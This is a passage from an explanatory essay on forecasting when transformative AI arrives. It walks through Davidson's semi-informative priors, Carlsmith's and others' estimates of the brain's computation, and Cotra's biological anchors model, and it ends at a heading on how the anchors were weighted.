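1956 is a natural starting point, but Davidson also considered 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to one estimate of the brain's. If earlier attempts had no real chance because computers were too weak, their failure is weak evidence about later ones. The table shows that the later start matters a good deal if *f* is high. If *f* is low, it hardly matters, because AGI was unlikely to arrive before 2000 anyway.

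With *f* at 1/300, Davidson's estimate of the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.1% if the count starts in 5000 BC instead of 1956, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since civilisation began. He weighted years by technological progress, which made the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 worth 139 modern years. Counting every year as an equal trial would cut the chance to about 0.2%, but a year in ancient Sumer saw much less technological progress than a year in the 1990s, and there were no computers.

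Another reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the prior should favour an earlier arrival. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially from the first idea of AI until its creation, half of them live within one doubling time of its creation, so a person picked at random from the group should expect to be near it. This is self-sampling again, and it has the same weakness as in the hinge argument, since the result depends on whom one counts. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, and an enthusiast in the 1960s could have reasoned in the same way.

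### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which 100,000 people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

He used percentages because of a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which

rate of improvement in technology = *δLA*^*φ*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If *φ* is below 1, as the evidence from other fields suggests, each 1% increase in total researcher-years raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If *φ* is 0.5, *A* rises by about 2%. Davidson also assumed that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. On this definition, a field growing at a steady rate goes through the same number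 of trials every year, and a faster-growing field goes through more.

He then chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year for two decades. At that rate, each calendar year contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure become about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(159 + 299 + 40), or about 8%, double the calendar-year figure. Fast growth also adds past failures, but when *f* is low, they lower the forecast less than the extra future trials raise it.

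Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far. He started from the amount of computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost around $4.6 million to train, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute had therefore grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude.

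To set *f* for these trials, Davidson needed an exchange rate between compute and research. OpenAI had found that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, fell 44-fold in seven years. This is about 5.5 halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so Davidson treated five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. A tenfold increase in compute is then equivalent to about 11 ordinary years of research. He expected the price of compute to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and considered spending of $100 million or $100 billion on the largest run. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower figure and 13% with the higher.

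The exchange rate between compute and researcher-years is uncertain because it comes from one benchmark. The 7% becomes 13% if one doubling of compute equals one doubling of researcher-years, and 4.4% if it takes ten doublings of compute.

Compute trials have accumulated quickly since then. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, which amounts to about ten ordinary years' worth of trials in two years. At that pace, the growth that Davidson's lower spending figure allowed by 2036 would take about seven years instead of sixteen.

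Each larger model that isn't AGI also counts as more failures, but these reduce the chance of AGI only slightly. If all that growth failed to produce AGI, another increase of the same size would still have a 6.5% chance of producing it, compared with 7% the first time. The chance of AGI per calendar year is therefore higher while growth is faster. A hiring boom raises that chance more slowly, because researcher-years are counted from 1956 and a sudden increase in the number of researchers takes years to add much to the total.

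Spending can't grow at this rate forever. For his long-range forecast, Davidson assumed that spending would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stay there, and that growth in the number of researchers would slow to 4% a year. These assumptions are partly why his probabilities rise so slowly after 2036.

### How much of a burden remains

Davidson's best guess combines these approaches. He relied on intuition to set the initial weights, giving 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. If that failure had a 50% chance under one approach and a 25% chance under another, the first approach's weight would double relative to the second's.

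The result is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky also gives about 13% by 2060, with a range of 3 to 25%. The table shows the Bayes factors that would move these priors to his own probabilities.

| Year | Davidson's best guess (range) | Karnofsky's probability | Bayes factor from best guess | Bayes factor from low and high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | 10% | 1.3 | 11 and 0.5 |
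| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | 50% | 7 | 32 and 3 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | two-thirds | 8 | 38 and 4 |

Karnofsky concludes that there isn't "an enormous burden of proof", and on these numbers he is right. With the hinge prior, he needed a factor of 180 to 430. The largest factor in the table here is 38, and a single flag from the valve inspector's test had a factor of 20. At the high end of Davidson's range, a forecaster would need evidence *against* AGI to bring the chance by 2036 down to 10%. Karnofsky also needs slightly smaller factors than those in the table, because he is forecasting PASTA rather than AGI.

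But the prior for AGI by 2036 has fallen since 2021. Davidson calculated that his central estimate would drop from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, largely because less time would remain. Raising 4.6% to a 10% chance by 2036 requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 2.3.

A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 8% and then updates on the biological anchors is partly counting the same evidence twice. Most of the 30% weight on compute went to versions that use biological figures to set *f* or the starting point. One version gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. Another uses all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution as its benchmark. Davidson acknowledged that using biological figures departed from the spirit of his project. Starting from the calendar-year figure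 of about 4% avoids the double counting and raises the factor needed to reach 10% from 1.3 to about 2.5.

### Does research behave like repeated trials?

The assumption that matters most in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* is that the development of AGI is a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are independent attempts with the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. This is easy to miss among the report's tables, but Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer with diagrams, states it near the top. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state all their assumptions at the start with those in which readers have to dig for them.

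Scientists, however, build on earlier results, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability, which in the commenter's view makes the prior "useless".

The objection holds for the first trial, but a forecaster never has to judge that trial directly. An *f* of 1/300 implies that a field like AI has about a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century, and people can debate that claim using the history of other fields. Davidson also pointed out that one could drop the trials and treat the formula as a way to spread probability over the total effort that AGI will take.

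To test how much the assumption matters, he modelled AGI as requiring several separate achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. He kept the chance of success within the first century unchanged. With *f* at 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He got similar results when the achievements had to come one after another. He acknowledges that the argument that other models would give similar answers is not conclusive.

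These results depend on not knowing how many achievements remain. If the person in isolation knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, just one may be missing. Suppose she learns that three independent achievements are missing and that researchers have been attempting each since 1956. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each has only a 20% chance of success by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. The chance of all three by 2120 is still 22%. Davidson thought it aggressive to assume that the achievements are independent, since a breakthrough on one could help with the others. But the example shows how much knowing what is missing could change a forecast, and his method deliberately leaves that knowledge out.

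## Estimates of how much computation the brain performs

Some versions of Davidson's prior used figures for how much computation a human brain performs. Researchers can't measure this directly because neurons don't carry out floating-point operations, so they estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of all that steel, but this doesn't tell you the minimum, since a better design might need far fewer. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer until you say what you want to know.

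### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec became interested in the question in the early 1970s, when he found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for simple stereo vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do.

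For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started from the retina, because scientists understood roughly what it does. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
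3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With either method, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does as much computation per neuron or per cubic centimetre as the retina does.

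In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1 in 30, in which case the near-equal play of Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it was 1 in 3,000, the same reasoning would put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second.

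### What Moravec forecast

Moravec's dates are often cited as a failed prediction. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) presents him as having forecast strong AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, called this uncharitable in a comment on the essay. He quoted a sentence about hardware from *Mind Children*, in which Moravec assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate and worked out when people could buy 10¹³ operations per second, his figure for matching a human. Supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would get there by 2030.

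The writer Gwern made a similar point about Moravec's 1998 projections, in which cheap hardware was a prerequisite for the research rather than its result. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed *Mind Children* and found that Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

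Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998. The 50-year remark counts against this, because it implies a date of 2038, which is close to 2040. Christiano's reading fits the quoted sentence better, but Moravec did make his hardware forecast easy to confuse with his forecast of human-level intelligence. In 2004 he listed his hardware dates as the dates when he expected human-level robotic intelligence to arrive. Carlsmith notes that Moravec had also told a critic that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

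Moravec's earlier forecast did well on hardware. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a cluster that exceeded 10¹³ operations per second for about $6 million. By 2020 a V100, an AI training chip, cost about $10,000 and could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, ten years ahead of schedule, although Moravec's operations and FLOP are not quite the same unit. Moravec's 1998 article had raised the target to 10¹⁴ and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

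### Kurzweil's count of connections

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection. His estimate was 200 times Moravec's figure from the year before.

The 200 is the weakest of these numbers. Kurzweil's 2005 book allows five milliseconds for a connection to reset, so 200 per second is the rate for a connection that never pauses. Real neurons are inactive most of the time. A 2003 energy budget by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which Carlsmith relies on, implies that an average of 1.8 firings per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. If each connection is active between once every ten seconds and once a second, Kurzweil's own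 count of connections gives only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ activations per second.

In 2005 he also gave figures of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ from simulations of particular brain regions, and an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for simulating an individual's personality.

### Carlsmith's count of spikes

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and grouped the evidence under four estimation methods. He gives the most weight to the *mechanistic method*, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

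A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of other neurons. In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one FLOP to simulate, because the computer only has to add the synapse's strength to a running total for the receiving neuron.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
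| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching all synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The high figure of 100 FLOP per spike covers a published estimate that modeling how a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds takes 40 FLOP. The other 60 FLOP are a margin for whatever else the simple model omits.

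The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. Doing this every 10 milliseconds with the simple rule used in artificial neural networks adds about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, would require about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than necessary.

For learning, he allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one, and many of the brain's learning processes are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. The components are all so uncertain that he leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ instead of adding them up.

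These figures are low because they are based on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed intervals. Updating every synapse once a millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

### Regions, energy and communication

The *functional method* estimates how much computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith reviews published functional estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He gives them less weight than the mechanistic ones, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing. He still treats estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low. Some recent neural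 networks that predict how retinal cells fire need far more computation, but he considers them weaker evidence still.

The *limit method* uses physics to set an upper bound. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Anders Sandberg assumed a smaller minimum energy and put the bound at about 2 × 10²². These figures limit the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain only if the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP the computer would need to do the same work. Carlsmith doesn't think the method is conclusive, but he finds it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds the bound.

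The *communication method* starts from how fast signals pass between the brain's parts. The research group AI Impacts estimated this rate and compared it with the rates in several computers, whose communication speed and FLOP/s rise together. If brains had the same ratio of FLOP/s to communication speed, they would perform the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason to expect this, and Carlsmith included the method mainly to encourage others to work on it.

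### Who has to prove what about the brain

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's task performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. If those probabilities were exactly 50% and 10%, the other 40% would be spread over the six orders of magnitude in between. He warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

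Neuroscience can't yet narrow estimates of the brain's computation much. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. Better data might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated computer chip that they could observe and alter in every detail, and the techniques did not reveal how the chip processes information.

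Because the evidence is thin, the burden of proof matters a lot. Some of the experts start from simple models that have had some success and want a strong reason to add anything, while others start from the full complexity of the biology and want a strong reason to leave anything out. Carlsmith points out that if either side demands proof before departing from its default, nobody is likely to provide it.

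Carlsmith responds by separating how scientists should study the brain from how people should bet on what those scientists will find. A neuroscientist may have good reason to keep a detail in the model until someone shows it is irrelevant, but a forecaster has to estimate the probability that it matters. Carlsmith adds that being unable to rule out a high figure is no reason to make it the best guess.

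### Why the figure could be higher

Carlsmith's largest doubt about how neurons fire concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that so much is required. When the researchers removed the effects of a single type of receptor from the simulation, a network with one small hidden layer could predict its output.

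Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence. The work was new and unpublished at the time, the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and they predicted voltages and individual spikes more precisely than may be needed to reproduce what the brain does. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system itself could perform. For example, forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, which could not themselves do a supercomputer's computations.

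Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and the final step that turns the sum into an output takes ten, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which adds up its own 100 inputs and performs its own ten-FLOP step before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a tree can't have more branches than inputs, even the most elaborate one would need about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple neuron.

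But this comparison counts computation for every input at every step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts it only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second, about one spike arrives each millisecond. If the computer also had to update 100 branches every millisecond, the computation required could rise a hundredfold.

Learning could raise the figure too. Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses. Another researcher, Upinder Bhalla, estimates that chemical computation inside each neuron runs at about a million steps per second. At one FLOP per step, the whole brain would perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

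Most of the much higher figures are estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, rather than the computation a brain performs. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that a simulation would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, if it modelled populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, if it modelled the random behaviour of single molecules. The higher figure is relevant to AI only if thinking depends on what each molecule does.

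### How a computer could manage with less

Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applied the mechanistic method to the V100 chip as if he didn't know how it worked. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

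An estimate based on counting synapses could be wrong in the same way if groups of neurons together do what a computer can do with a single number. Researchers have found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can vary in only about ten independent ways. Some of this redundancy may protect against noise. Averaging 100 unreliable neurons cuts their random error by a factor of ten, provided their errors are independent, while a digital computer can store one accurate number.

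Computers also take their steps much faster. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain that has to react within a second can't work through a long sequence of steps and has to do many things at once. A machine searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million can find it in 20 steps by halving the list each time, but if it has time for only one step, it must compare all million entries at once.

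These examples show that a computer could need less computation than the brain performs, but not how much less in practice. Face recognition may have no shortcut comparable to alphabetical order. Artificial neural networks also do most of their arithmetic in parallel and at low precision, so they make limited use of either advantage. Christiano expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible.

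In an analogue circuit, two currents add when they meet in a wire, while a digital chip needs many transistors to compute the same sum. If neurons exploit physics in this way, imitating them could take many FLOP. Carlsmith still finds the mechanistic arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for the brain because a more efficient program could do the same work risks counting that saving again as future algorithmic progress, since someone has to discover the program first.

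### Running a brain and producing one

All these figures estimate the computation needed to run a system that already works. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, 400 times the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough. He did not conclude from this that human-level AI was close, because nobody had the software. FLOP/s also do not measure memory or how fast a machine can move data. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

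Developers produce machine learning software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would match the brain, whereas Cotra used Carlsmith's work as one input to an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities.

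## How the biological anchors model turns brain estimates into dates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when an AI developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about TAI if people ran many copies of it. She defined TAI as AI that would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

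She first estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, then projects when somebody could afford that many. She uses the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for when TAI arrives. Developers might reach TAI sooner by combining several specialised models, or later if they lack suitable training data.

In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested to Cotra that it might be more natural to extrapolate from AI's own record. She replied that nobody agrees on what to plot. Some people had told her that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others said AI had solved vision, hearing, movement and language, so it was a couple of years away. She thought biological quantities narrowed her own uncertainty to between 10 and 80 years, because they at least have a unit.

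The biological anchors model only helps predict dates if compute is what limits AI progress. Epoch AI gives some evidence that it is. Many of the algorithms that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them.

### A childhood and the whole of evolution

Two of Cotra's six anchors count the computation that produced human intelligence. For the *lifetime anchor*, she treats growing up as the training run. She takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, close to Carlsmith's central figure, and supposes that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity:

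10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only about ten times the compute that DeepMind had used by 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra's median for this anchor is much higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP, because she makes two corrections.

The larger adjustment, a factor of 1,000, allows for training methods that are worse than a child's way of learning. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played for 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for 10,000. In a brief comparison by Christiano, things people build tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a machine would need extra training to acquire. This evidence doesn't establish a factor of exactly 1,000,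 and Cotra says she settled on it "somewhat arbitrarily". The factor raises the figure to 10²⁷, the number Epoch AI gives before the final adjustment.

The other factor of ten comes from the fact that nobody had built TAI by 2020. AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million, and Cotra thought companies would have spent far more than that if it could have bought them a transformative model. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP. She applied a discount between 10²³ and 10²⁷ that shrank as the requirement rose, and none above that. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved the median of the rest to 10²⁸.

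Cotra told Filan that people who expect TAI within about five years think she has too much faith in markets. She accepted that she was partly ruling out their view in advance. Her inference works only if some company would have recognised the opportunity and known how to set up the training.

For the *evolution anchor*, Cotra adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons:

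1. The earliest nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Tiny animals outnumbered all others for most of that time, so she takes the nematode, a small worm, as typical. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 10⁴ FLOP/s.
3. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today. Taking 10²¹ gives 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the whole population.
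4. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Large brains add little to the total. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms, but people did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

Cotra left her evolution estimate at 10⁴¹ FLOP, although she thought researchers could do better than natural selection. Population sizes were not optimized to save computation, and luck often determined which animals bred. On the other hand, her count omits computation from before true neurons evolved, and simulating an early animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few neurons. She called leaving the figure unchanged "an easy fudge" and said she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

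### A network the size of a brain

Counting computation in nature gives figures 17 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra relied more on three *neural network anchors*, for which she asked how much it would cost to train a network about as large as the brain if it learned in the way existing networks do. Her formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*.

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time covers about 1,000 subjective seconds in that time. *P* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of data points the model needs, and *H* is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

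Cotra's central value for *F* is 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. The factor of ten combines two guesses. A transformative model might not have to do everything a person can, which could lower the figure by a factor of ten. But human designs are often worse than natural ones by a factor of about 100. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make relative to their visual performance.

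She estimated *P* from *F* using the typical ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. They perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a transformative model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep up with human reading, speech and reactions. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She chose a value of about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

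Cotra estimated the number of data points from machine learning theory and experiments, especially a 2020 study in which Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of different sizes. She set the exponent *α* at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. The study's models had up to a billion parameters, so her estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters extends the trend by more than five orders of magnitude.

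Cotra worked through a smaller case to show why nobody had yet trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposed that this needs a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with an *F* of 10¹¹ and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and that each data point is an hour of play:

- The model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 data points, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰.
- Each takes 3,600 subjective seconds at 10¹¹ FLOP, or 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
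- The training run therefore takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the run would cost about $200 million, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had spent that much on a machine that learns games.

The same calculation for a brain-sized model gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, about two per parameter. If each lasts 32 subjective seconds, training takes 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra's median for data points of that length is lower, about 10³¹ FLOP. She combined full probability distributions for the inputs, so her medians may not equal the product of the central values.

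An error in the estimate of the brain's computation leads to an error almost twice as large, in orders of magnitude, in the estimate of training computation. If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP/s as Cotra assumed, the model must too, and it also has ten times as many parameters, which need about six times as much data. Training then requires about 63 times as much computation. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the resulting range for training computation covers about seven.

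### Effective horizon length

Cotra considered *H*, the *effective horizon length*, the largest source of uncertainty in these anchors. This is the amount of data, measured in subjective time, needed to tell whether a change made a model better or worse. A language model gets feedback on its guess after every word. A program that plays StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets any, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. If the horizon is 1,000 times as long, training takes 1,000 times as much compute.

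The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

Noisy feedback differs from delayed feedback. If a trainer tells an image classifier only half the time whether it was right, the classifier needs more images, but it can process them all at once. Someone making coffee has to fill the pot, wait and pour before finding out whether it worked. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but less willing to assume that they would have the same horizon, because horizons had already grown from about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 to minutes for Dota and StarCraft.

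Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. She thought a model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy on its own. She doubted researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called *meta-learning*. Evolution seems to have done something similar by selecting animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. As a first guess, then, it could take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two models learns better.

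Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might turn out shorter:

- **People can supply early feedback.** Children brush their teeth because an adult approves today, although the benefit comes years later. Trainers could reward a model in the same way.
- **Long tasks can consist of short ones.** Karnofsky gives the example of an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step.
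- **Short lessons may generalise.** A model that has really learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers can also add very large ones.
- **Long lessons may be simple.** If 999 data points out of 1,000 last one second each and the other lasts 10,000 seconds, the average is only about 11 seconds.

If 1% of the data points have to last a year, the average horizon is at least 3.7 days, however short the others are. Cotra tried a model in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes when *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years when *q* is 0.2. Nobody knows the right value of *q*, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

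Cotra dealt with this by dividing the range into three parts. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, medium ones from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Within each part, she treated every order of magnitude as equally likely.

According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought the most important tasks would turn out to have short horizons. When Filan asked what evidence would change her mind, Cotra suggested training a model on a puzzle game that takes good players an hour and gives no score until they finish. If that took much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put far more weight on short horizons. Nobody had yet studied effective horizon length directly.

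### The genome anchor

With a long horizon, a brain-sized network takes an enormous amount of compute to train, largely because it has so many parameters. But evolution searched through genomes rather than every possible brain, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. For the *genome anchor*, Cotra kept the brain-like *F* and a horizon of one to 32 years but replaced 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 7.5 × 10⁸, one per byte. This lowers the median estimate of training compute from about 10³⁸ FLOP to about 3 × 10³³.

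She doubted that researchers could soon build such a model. It would perform millions of FLOP for each parameter, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and its designers would need to know how genes specify a brain or find a substitute for that process. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a normal network's training has to involve long horizons.

The video game provides some evidence against either reading. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If the number of data points depended on the genome, researchers could have trained a model that learns video games quickly for $2 million to $3 million, rather than $200 million. Several groups had tried meta-learning by 2020, and none had come close. Their failures are limited evidence, because an attempt could also fail for lack of suitable games to train on.

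### How Cotra weighted the anchors

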